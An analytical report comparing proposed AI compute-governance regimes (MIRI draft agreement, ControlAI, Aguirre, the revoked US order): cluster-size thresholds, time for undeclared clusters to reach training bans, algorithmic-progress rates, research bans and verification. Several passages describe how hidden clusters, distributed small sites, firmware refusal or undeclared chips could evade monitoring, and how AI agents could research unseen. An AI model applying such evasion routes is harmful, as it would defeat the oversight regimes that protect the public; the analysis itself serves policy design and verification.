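| Proposal | What it counts | Who reports | What the university must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Transfers of advanced chips | Producers, sellers and resellers | Nothing, unless it resells the chips |
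| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips, their owners and their use | Chipmakers, owners and cloud companies | Register the chips and their purpose, and perhaps renew licences |
| Wasil and colleagues | Whatever the agreement limits | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Baker and colleagues | Projects with thousands of chips | Large owners and users | Probably nothing |
| Harack and colleagues | Computation in data centres, including small ones | Depends on the agreement | Possibly install verification devices |
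| Dean and Larsen | Computing power that frontier companies use | Those companies | Nothing |
| MIRI draft | Clusters above 16 H100s | Owners, through their governments | Declare the cluster and accept monitoring |

The pause button could be the most demanding of the alternatives. If each licence covered 10^21 FLOP per chip, the university would need new licences every 23 days while the chips were busy. A larger allowance would make renewals less frequent but weaken the control. Dean and Larsen's plan would involve the university only if a frontier company used its chips, and the company would then have to include them in its own log.

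Half of the alternatives would probably exempt the university. ControlAI's threshold of about 100 H100s would also exempt it. This is an advantage for anyone who thinks 40 chips are harmless, but MIRI does not. Under MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, the 40 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 292 days.

A registry alone might show that the university owned 40 chips, but it wouldn't show whether they formed one cluster or sat in five unconnected laboratories. It also wouldn't establish whether 40 was too many.

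### The case for a cluster size

The strongest argument for a cluster threshold is that it can cover chips sold before the rules took effect. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and would ship another 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. A registry of transfers records only transfers made after it begins, so a chip bought in 2023 and never resold might never appear in it. A cluster threshold puts the duty on whoever has the chips now, regardless of when they bought them.

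Even a small gap in the records could matter. If the registry missed one in every thousand of two million H100s, 2,000 chips would be unrecorded. Together they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months, or form 125 clusters of 16.

Belfield responds that stockpiling chips is a poor investment because chips improve so quickly that old ones soon become uncompetitive. This argument is persuasive for a company trying to keep up with its rivals, but much less so under a ban, when the rivals have stopped. An H100 will be as fast in 2030 as it was in 2023, and better algorithms will let its owner do more with it.

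Limits built into new chips also don't cover existing chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding controls to older chips or gradually phasing them out. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips of all types that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. They think inspectors could perhaps trace where many existing chips are and who owns them. Tracing would narrow the gap at far lower cost, but it would work best for owners who don't try to conceal their chips.

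The alternatives also require someone to decide what counts as large or small. Belfield's export ban applies to "large quantities" of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have cloud companies check customers above a set amount of computing power, and Baker and colleagues would consider exempting small users from chip tracking. Lifland's auditors must check declared computing power and rule out hidden computing power. They can't search for every chip, so they must decide how much hidden computing power is too small to matter.

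An owner can't comply with a rule about "thousands" of chips without knowing whether 1,900 is allowed, and a court would have trouble punishing anyone for guessing wrong. Baker and colleagues are right that no particular number has special significance, but with a definite cluster size, even a somewhat arbitrary one, the university would know whether it has to register.

A cluster threshold is weak on its own because it relies on owners to report their clusters. It works better combined with sales records, which don't depend on owners and come from companies that may have no reason to help a buyer cheat. The MIRI draft already calls for countries to list chips' serial numbers where available, so inspectors could compare those lists with Nvidia's sales records and ask the last known buyer about any missing chip.

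## The thresholds compared on one scale

Four of the proposals set a definite cluster-size threshold for owners: the 2023 US executive order and the plans from Aguirre, ControlAI and MIRI. At 16-bit precision, these thresholds range from 16 to about 101,000 H100s.

| Proposal | Cluster threshold | In H100s | Owner's duty | What counts as one cluster | Training thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
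| US order (revoked) | 10^20 operations/s | 101,000 | Report its existence, location and computing power | One data centre with links above 100 gigabits per second | 10^26 FLOP (report) |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 | Keep renewing permission from a remote governor | Chips with "high-speed" links, undefined | 10^25 FLOP (register), 10^27 FLOP (ban) |
| ControlAI | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | Get a licence, track hardware and check customers | Undefined | 10^25 FLOP (licence), 10^27 FLOP (ban) |
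| MIRI | 16 H100s | 16 | Declare the cluster and accept monitoring | Chips in one place, with links above 25 gigabits per second, or working together | 10^22 FLOP (approval), 10^24 FLOP (ban) |

Reading the first three thresholds as 8-bit speeds would halve them to about 50,600, 506 and 51 chips. MIRI's would stay at 16 chips because its measure multiplies speed by bit length. ControlAI's threshold is therefore between three and six times as high as MIRI's, depending on the reading.

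MIRI's threshold also has a memory limit, which some owners would reach first. Scher and colleagues set this limit at 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s, to prevent illicit training spread over many small sites. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an owner could keep only nine H200s undeclared.

The definition of a cluster also affects who is covered. Suppose a company has 2,000 H100s, split evenly between two buildings across town from each other and connected by a fast cable. ControlAI's and MIRI's thresholds would cover either building on its own. Under Aguirre's plan, each building is about 1% below the threshold, so the company needs the governor's permission only if the cable counts as a high-speed link.

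Koopmanschap and Barten published a table of thresholds in July 2026 that gives the same figures for the three plans, but two of its categories are less precise than the original texts. It lists ControlAI's ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, which applies to a cluster, alongside Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, which applies to how fast an AI system may run. It also describes Aguirre's lower thresholds as a licensing regime. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* only require developers to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, though the governor's permission for large clusters is closer to a licence.

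### Time to reach the ban

How well a cluster threshold protects the accompanying training ban depends on how long a cluster just under the threshold would take to reach the banned amount of training, so that time is a better measure than the number of chips.

The calculation assumes that the cluster runs day and night at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, that the owner never adds or replaces chips, and that all the work goes into a single training run. For ControlAI, the time is 10^27 ÷ (10^17 × 0.5), or 2 × 10^10 seconds, which is about 630 years. The same method gives the other times:

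| Proposal | Lower training threshold | Time to reach it | Training ban | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order | 10^26 FLOP | 23 days | None | – |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 231 days | 10^27 FLOP | 63 years |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 years | 10^27 FLOP | 630 years |
| MIRI | 10^22 FLOP | 15 days | 10^24 FLOP | 4 years |

Training on the same chips with 8-bit numbers would halve all of these times if each operation still counted in full. MIRI's time would fall from four years to two, the figure its drafters calculated. At 20% utilisation, training would take two and a half times as long in every case.

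MIRI's threshold allows the fewest chips but leaves the least time before a violator reaches the ban, because MIRI's ban is set a thousand times lower than the other two. The largest unmonitored cluster MIRI allows is 1/63 the size of Aguirre's. It would have to be a thousandth the size of Aguirre's, or about one H100, for a violator to need the same 63 years to reach the ban. Matching ControlAI's 630 years would require a threshold of a tenth of an H100, which is less than a third of one RTX 4090 gaming card.

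If MIRI banned training runs only above 10^27 FLOP, rather than 10^24, and still accepted that a cluster at its threshold could reach the ban in four years, the threshold could rise from 16 H100s to 16,000, far above ControlAI's and Aguirre's. So someone who finds the 16-chip limit absurdly strict mostly disagrees with the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

The ban doesn't explain the other two cluster thresholds nearly as well. Completing 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 64,000 H100s, so ControlAI and Aguirre could have set their thresholds much higher without weakening the ban.

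ControlAI's threshold makes more sense as support for its training licence, because an owner without a compute licence would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's plan requires registration at the same figure, but an owner just below his cluster threshold could reach it in under eight months. The owners' reports of total computation provide a second check, because the appendixes don't exempt small clusters from reporting.

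### How much the extra time is worth

If a ban on training compute is set well below the point of danger, it is less worrying that a cluster could reach it quickly. A model trained with slightly more compute than MIRI's ban allows would probably be weaker than many that are already public, and 16 H100s would take 4,000 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

But MIRI's agreement might have to last for decades. Over 20 years, 16 undeclared H100s could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for five banned training runs or one as large as the run that produced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. In the same time, a cluster just under ControlAI's threshold would perform only 3% of the FLOP at which that plan's ban begins.

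The calculation also assumes that a violator has only one cluster. Four clusters of 16 H100s, worth about $2 million in total, could break MIRI's ban by completing a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year if they worked together efficiently. Far fewer people could afford the roughly $1.9 billion worth of chips needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, whether the violator divided the chips into 63 clusters just under Aguirre's threshold or 630 just under ControlAI's.

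The MIRI draft forbids owners from combining small stockpiles and restricts research on distributed training methods that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The research restriction matters more under this draft than it would under the other two, because a violator has to coordinate so few sites.

Better algorithms would shrink the differences between the plans. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, a cluster just under MIRI's threshold could match the capability of today's 10^24 FLOP model with a one-year run after about 1.3 years. Matching a 10^27 FLOP model with a run of the same length would take 3.8 years of progress under Aguirre's threshold and 5.9 under ControlAI's. ControlAI's margin is more than 150 times as long as MIRI's, but algorithmic progress would erase it less than five years later.

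Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would reduce MIRI's four years to less than seven months, Aguirre's 63 years to about nine, and ControlAI's 630 years to about 88.

### What the plans have in common

All four proposals use computing speed to decide which clusters to cover. The three later plans ban the largest training runs and place a lighter duty on smaller ones, whereas the American order had no ban. Koopmanschap and Barten find four other measures in all three plans: approval before some training runs, a way to shut chips down, a registry of chip locations, and reports on how much computation is used.

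Each proposal also lets an authority revise its numbers. In the MIRI draft, the emergency power to lower the cluster threshold also covers the training limits and the boundaries of restricted research.

Being able to change these thresholds together is useful because a change to one affects the others. If MIRI's authority cut the training ban to a third of its present level and left the cluster threshold alone, the time a cluster at the threshold would need to reach the ban would fall from four years to 16 months. To keep it at four years, the authority would have to lower the cluster threshold to about five H100s. Aguirre's plan is less clear about whether his agency could change the thresholds together. If it cut the training cap tenfold but couldn't change the cluster threshold, the time to reach the cap would fall from 63 years to about six.

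### Where the plans differ

The order was mainly meant to gather information for the government, while the three later plans aim to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre also wants to prevent AGI, and MIRI wants development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The larger disagreement is over how to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

Aguirre's appendixes sort AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one of these, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, would face no requirements before training unless it exceeded the computation caps. A system strong in all three would need a national authority to approve its safety plan in advance, even if it used little computation. ControlAI likewise prohibits certain capabilities in models of any size. Both plans can safely set a high limit on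 computation if these other rules work.

MIRI relies much more on the computation limits, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Its draft presumes that anyone who exceeds those limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be in the same legal position as one trying to build superintelligence. The company could have asked for an exception beforehand, since the authority may exempt activities it considers safe.

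The plans also differ in how far they rely on controls built into chips. Aguirre's governor depends on them, and *Keep the Future Human* suggests that chips could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation used in a training run. MIRI would have inspectors check the code and data in person. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could get around today's remote controls, for example by refusing to update the firmware. They expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, and retrofitting existing chips to take one or two more years if governments are already tracking them.

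Short of destroying the chips, MIRI sees no workable alternative to bringing clusters into declared facilities until secure controls become available. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's includes this step. MIRI might not need it once those controls exist, so part of its disagreement with Aguirre is about timing. ControlAI relies more on companies, which would have to track their own hardware and check their customers.

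Restrictions on research are the clearest difference. MIRI would ban or monitor work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and new ways to manufacture them, while allowing research on specific applications such as drug discovery. Aguirre's implementation plan has no such rule and leaves the agency to lower the computation limits as algorithms improve.

ControlAI's position is in between, because it would prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems. When ControlAI published a summary of *A Narrow Path* online, one reader objected that this rule would be either too unpopular to introduce or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation, and not code written by people. The reader answered that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, is produced this way, so the rule would still be a heavy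 burden. The rule would also leave human researchers free to look for better algorithms, as long as they didn't use found systems to help.

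## How low a threshold must go to catch AI research

The owner of a hidden cluster can use it to train a large model, but can also run small experiments in search of better training methods, then use the results or pass them to someone with more chips. The experiments need far less hardware. At the MIRI drafters' settings, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the draft bans training. In that time, they could instead run 25,000 repetitions of all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

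A drafter who derives a threshold from a training limit therefore learns little about how much research the threshold would prevent. The amount depends on how many ideas a cluster's owner can test and how large a test must be for its result to be trustworthy.

### The hardware behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to measure how much compute algorithmic innovations require. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement. The study catalogues 36 innovations that developers used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models with detailed technical reports. All 36 concern the main training run. They include the transformer, ways of splitting text into tokens, and methods of spreading one training run across many chips.

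For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP used to train all the models in its experiments and the theoretical speed of the hardware. The transformer's inventors trained each model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 23 hours at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

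Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation. Eight of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their developers didn't have to train a whole model to know the results would match. Some still needed hundreds of chips for a short test.

Among the other 27 innovations, the computation used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year for the innovations where Barnett could estimate it. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips.

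Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half, as would a cap on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The appendix gives hardware speeds for 23 of the innovations, which can be compared with the thresholds in the draft agreements. The last column below shows how long each cluster would need to match the most computation used for any of the 36 innovations, which was 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP for a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. The column assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, as the MIRI drafters do.

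| Cluster | Innovations developed on this much hardware or less | Time to perform 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 6 of 23 | 12 years |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 | 18 months |
| 16 H100s (MIRI) | 15 of 23 | 9 months |
| 101 H100s (ControlAI) | 20 of 23 | 6 weeks |
| 1,010 H100s (Aguirre) | 23 of 23 | 4.5 days |

Aguirre's threshold would have excluded none of these innovations, and ControlAI's would have excluded only three. MIRI's would have excluded eight, but seven of those are methods for training on many chips at once, which the owner of 16 chips has little use for. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers have to work hard just to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grow, so this work makes larger training runs possible without reducing the computation a given model needs.

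To exclude half of the 23 pieces of research, the threshold would have had to be as low as about 2.5 H100s. Even a threshold of one H100 would have left six, and five of those, including the transformer, needed less computing speed than a single RTX 4090 gaming card. No cluster threshold that exempts home computers would have caught all 23.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The hardware counts mostly describe older research. Barnett found no hardware figure for any of the eight innovations from 2024, and seven of those eight took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Newer work probably needs larger clusters than the table suggests, at least for researchers who want results quickly. Sixteen H100s could still perform the computation behind any one of the 36 innovations within a year, provided the models fit in memory and the experiments didn't need more chips at once.

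The study also covers only published experiments. Failed ideas and early trials can use a lot of computation, and other teams often do further work to confirm that an innovation holds up in larger models. Barnett therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on the computation researchers used. The same research might have been possible with less, because people with few chips would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

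The catalogue excludes some important research, namely post-training, which has since become a much larger part of AI development, and innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. It is also biased towards developers' own work, as DeepSeek itself produced five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that take significant computation would need 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The first figure is almost exactly Aguirre's threshold, and the second is the level at which MIRI would ban training. But the trend comes from researchers whose budgets were growing quickly, so it is weak evidence about what a secret laboratory with no prospect of getting more chips would need.

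A larger problem is that the catalogue counts every innovation equally. If the few most important innovations need large clusters, a threshold could slow progress considerably without affecting most of those listed.

### Innovations that pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper tried to identify which changes were responsible.

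They first altered a small transformer one component at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most changes increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Next they trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the main type of language model before the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

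Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute they give for a notable 2023 model. At that scale they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers provided a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data (Chinchilla scaling) a further factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to divide the credit. The two changes account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%. An earlier summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, gives 91% because it extrapolates to a larger training run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

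At the smallest scales tested, all the improvements together gave less than a 100-fold gain. This suggests that a limit on computation could slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Developers couldn't make full use of the innovations that work best in large models, and they might never notice those innovations, because a method's advantage may not show up in a small test.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility directly in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They distinguish compute-dependent advances, which help mainly in large training runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at any size. Among the compute-dependent advances, they estimate from published results that the transformer cut computation by a factor of 20 to 50, and that "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. They put the reduction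 from each of two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, at a factor of about 1.7.

They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. A gain of 2 in the table means that a model needed half as much computation as the unmodified version to reach the same error. A gain below 1 means that it needed more.

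| Method | Type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

Sparse attention nearly doubled the computation needed in the smaller model but made almost no difference in the larger one. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test would have dropped the idea.

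These results are suggestive at best. Both models are tiny, and the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank as the model grew. The figures for the compute-dependent methods also look inconsistent, because in the larger model both methods reached a slightly lower error than the unmodified version, which should have given them a gain of at least 1.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls may slow the most important advances but can't stop the rest. That would favour a low threshold as a way to slow research, though not to stop it completely.

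### Is a 16-chip cluster small?

The clusters in these proposals can do far larger training runs than those the experiments call small, so the evidence on scale is less reassuring for a treaty drafter than it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues found modest gains for training runs of about 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP. At the MIRI drafters' settings, 16 H100s perform 10^16 FLOP in less than a second. They would reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the estimated gain is 3,360-fold, in under ten days.

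A hidden laboratory with 16 chips could therefore have discovered and used most of the progress in that study. Its small scale would hold it back only if the next important innovations need much larger runs to show their value, and nobody knows whether they will.

Discovering an innovation can also take far less hardware than exploiting it. The transformer, by far the most valuable compute-dependent advance in either study, came from experiments on eight chips that were slow by today's standards. Even at that scale, it beat the best translation systems. The experiments behind Chinchilla scaling used much more compute, about 10^23 FLOP, but 16 H100s could do that much computation in 77 days.

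DeepSeek-V3 shows the same gap between research and use. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most important innovations behind this reduction work best at scale. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take six years on 16 H100s. The published experiments behind two of its main innovations took 1.2 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about three to four months each on the same chips.

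It is also unclear how much past progress depended on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and projected the results across several orders of magnitude. Their study also stops in 2023, leaves out post-training and doesn't test improvements in data. Better data may explain much of the recent progress, and it isn't clear that finding it takes a large cluster.

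### AI agents on one server

In 2026, AI agents began to find improvements on their own using hardware below MIRI's threshold. In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short test and keeps the change if the model's error falls. It then repeats this from the improved version.

Karpathy applied autoresearch to nanochat, an open-source project for training small chatbots. According to *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026), by March 2026 nanochat could train a model as good as GPT-2 in about two hours on one server with eight H100s, down from three hours a month earlier. In one 12-hour session, agents made 110 changes to the code.

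A longer session lasted about two days. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried some 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a 24-layer model, cutting the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle* gives the same figure.

If training efficiency normally improves threefold a year, an 11% saving is worth about five and a half weeks of progress. The same saving can't be expected from every two days of work, because the agent was tuning one small project towards one goal, and the easiest savings come first. GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, so the result is evidence about the research process more than about dangerous capabilities.

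Still, the process would be very hard to detect under the rules in the MIRI draft. Eight H100s are half the declaration threshold. A two-hour run on them takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, less than 1% of the total at which a developer needs approval. An agent could perform thousands of such runs without reaching either threshold. The draft's research restrictions would probably make the work illegal, but its hardware limits would not reveal it.

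METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists the nanochat result among anecdotes about agents speeding up AI research. It sees more value in public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small model as quickly as possible, because they allow direct comparison of agents' contributions with people's.

### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

Whoever finds them, better algorithms make every undeclared cluster more capable. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. The largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored then shrinks at the same rate:

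**equivalent threshold after t years = original threshold ÷ 3^t**

To give the same protection as on the first day, MIRI's threshold of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip after about 2.5 years. ControlAI's threshold of 101 chips would have to fall to one chip after 4.2 years, and Aguirre's threshold of 1,010 chips after 6.3 years. Those two take longer because they start higher, so the longer times don't make them safer.

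About a year after reaching one H100, each threshold would fall to the speed of an RTX 4090. For MIRI's threshold, this would happen roughly three and a half years into the agreement. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

Hardware growth adds to the problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between rival countries. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes development catches up with the paused frontier sooner, leaving its rivals less time to respond. The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting chip research and allowing limits on annual chip production.

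### Evidence on the threefold rate

The figure of three comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. A later calculation with updated data gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Several other approaches support a similar rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a threefold rate in 2025, with an interval from 2 to 40. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same computation to train but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a rate between 2 and 5.

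The computation needed to reach a given level of capability may have fallen much faster for recent models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the rate for each level of capability among models from 2023 to 2025, and finds a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. It forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with a range from 2 to 50, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

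Controlled experiments suggest smaller efficiency gains. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a test that combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the whole period and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The experimenters expected a low result because their runs were too small to benefit from scale-dependent methods and they didn't test synthetic data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1-fold a year after extrapolating to larger runs.

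The choice of rate matters more than the choice of threshold:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source | 16 chips to 1 | 101 chips to 1 | 1,010 chips to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Dwarkesh Podcast | 6.1 years | 10.2 years | 15.3 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 years | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
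| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 11 months | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

The highest rates probably overstate the danger from a hidden cluster. They measure how quickly developers can catch up with an existing capability, and one way to catch up is distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed to copy existing capabilities, but it doesn't by itself produce a model more capable than the best existing one. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models anyway.

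All of these rates also come from a period when thousands of people worked openly on AI with more chips each year. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that making the work illegal might cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would stretch the 2.5 years for MIRI's threshold to 25 years. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first and could use AI agents. Even so, a research ban could easily matter more than whether the threshold is 16 chips or 101.

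### Restricting research as well as chips

MIRI's drafters don't expect a cluster threshold to remain effective on its own as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea but seems necessary in this case.

An authority could anticipate steady progress and lower the threshold, but a sudden advance as large as the transformer might come with little warning. The drafters also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning might need far less computation. If one succeeded, the cluster threshold would offer little protection at any level.

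Under the draft, a technical body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which countries must monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

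Restricting AI research is more practical than it sounds if the relevant group is small. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. The drafters' precedents come mainly from nuclear weapons. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, and an international centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work.

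Restrictions on algorithms might still miss the main source of progress. If better data matters as much as the small-scale experiments suggest, a secret laboratory could improve its models just by choosing or generating better training text. Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI agreement, suggests that inspectors could review training data, but concedes that data improvements would be hard to define and detect.

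### What computing power can reveal about research

Scher's June 2026 paper examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban. Most machine learning ideas need testing on chips, which gives inspectors something to look for. But Scher cites Barnett's catalogue, in which about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, few enough to be "effectively undetectable".

Confirming that an idea works in large models takes more hardware. Researchers at AI companies report that many methods do well in small experiments but fail at scale. A secret project to advance the frontier would therefore eventually need a larger cluster, which would make it easier to notice. How much larger is uncertain, because it is not publicly known how much a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research.

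The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance. Whistleblowers and intelligence work, which depend more on people than on chips, are the most promising against secret projects. For clusters that inspectors already monitor, Scher emphasizes reviewing the training code for unfamiliar methods.

Suppose a secret laboratory uses eight H100s to find a training method that is ten times as efficient. To benefit fully, the laboratory would need thousands of chips, and nearly all clusters of that size are monitored. It would have to submit its code before training, and an automated reviewer could check whether each algorithm was already public or irrelevant to frontier AI. An algorithm that nobody could account for would be evidence of illegal research. The laboratory could avoid the review only by training on undeclared chips.

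This gives the cluster threshold a different job. It can't stop someone from discovering a better algorithm, but it can limit how much they gain from using it in secret. The three plans differ greatly here. Assume that a secret project improves its methods threefold a year for two years and then trains for one year on the largest cluster it may leave undeclared, again with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation:

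| Undeclared cluster | Computation in one year | Equivalent with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (MIRI) | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 101 H100s (ControlAI) | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,010 H100s (Aguirre) | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

With 16 chips, the project would produce a model about as strong as gpt-oss-120B, which is already public. With 101, it would use nearly as much computation as went into training Llama 3.1 405B, and with 1,010, more than half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in the largest training runs of 2025. A low threshold is therefore worth having even if it catches almost no research, and a plan with a high threshold depends more on preventing the research. Aguirre's plan has the highest threshold of the three but does not ban research.

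AI agents weaken the parts of a ban that rely on watching people. A secret project now needs both chips and rare expertise, so inspectors can look for either. Scher writes that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project will need only the chips. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware. A project might then have no staff who could report it or answer inspectors' questions.

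Scher therefore suggests keeping AI systems from becoming good at AI research. One possible rule would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. This would have been easier before 2026. Companies already use AI agents in their own research, so an agreement that came into force now would have to keep existing models off undeclared chips as well as stop developers from training better ones.

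## How many sites a low threshold covers and what enforcing it demands

A low threshold limits how much a secret project can compute only if it is enforced on every owner of a cluster above it. At 10,000 H100s, those owners are mostly large companies with perhaps several hundred sites between them. At 16 H100s, they also include university departments and small firms, and nobody knows how many owners there are.

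In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At about a kilowatt per chip, those sizes correspond to 10,000 and 100 H100s. For the largest sites, they added up the data centres that big technology companies report and checked the total against the industry's electricity use. Smaller sites are harder to count because companies that run their own data centres rarely publish anything about them. Pilz and Heim expect they missed many of these, and many sites in China.

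Most data centers run websites, banking systems and email, so the number that had 10,000 or even 100 AI chips in 2023 was much smaller than the total. Companies have built a great deal since then.

Going by the midpoints of the two estimates, the number of sites grows about 25-fold when the minimum size falls 100-fold. If this pattern continued down to 16 chips, there would be roughly 35,000 to 110,000 sites. That is closer to the number of server rooms an inspector might have to rule out than to the number of AI clusters.

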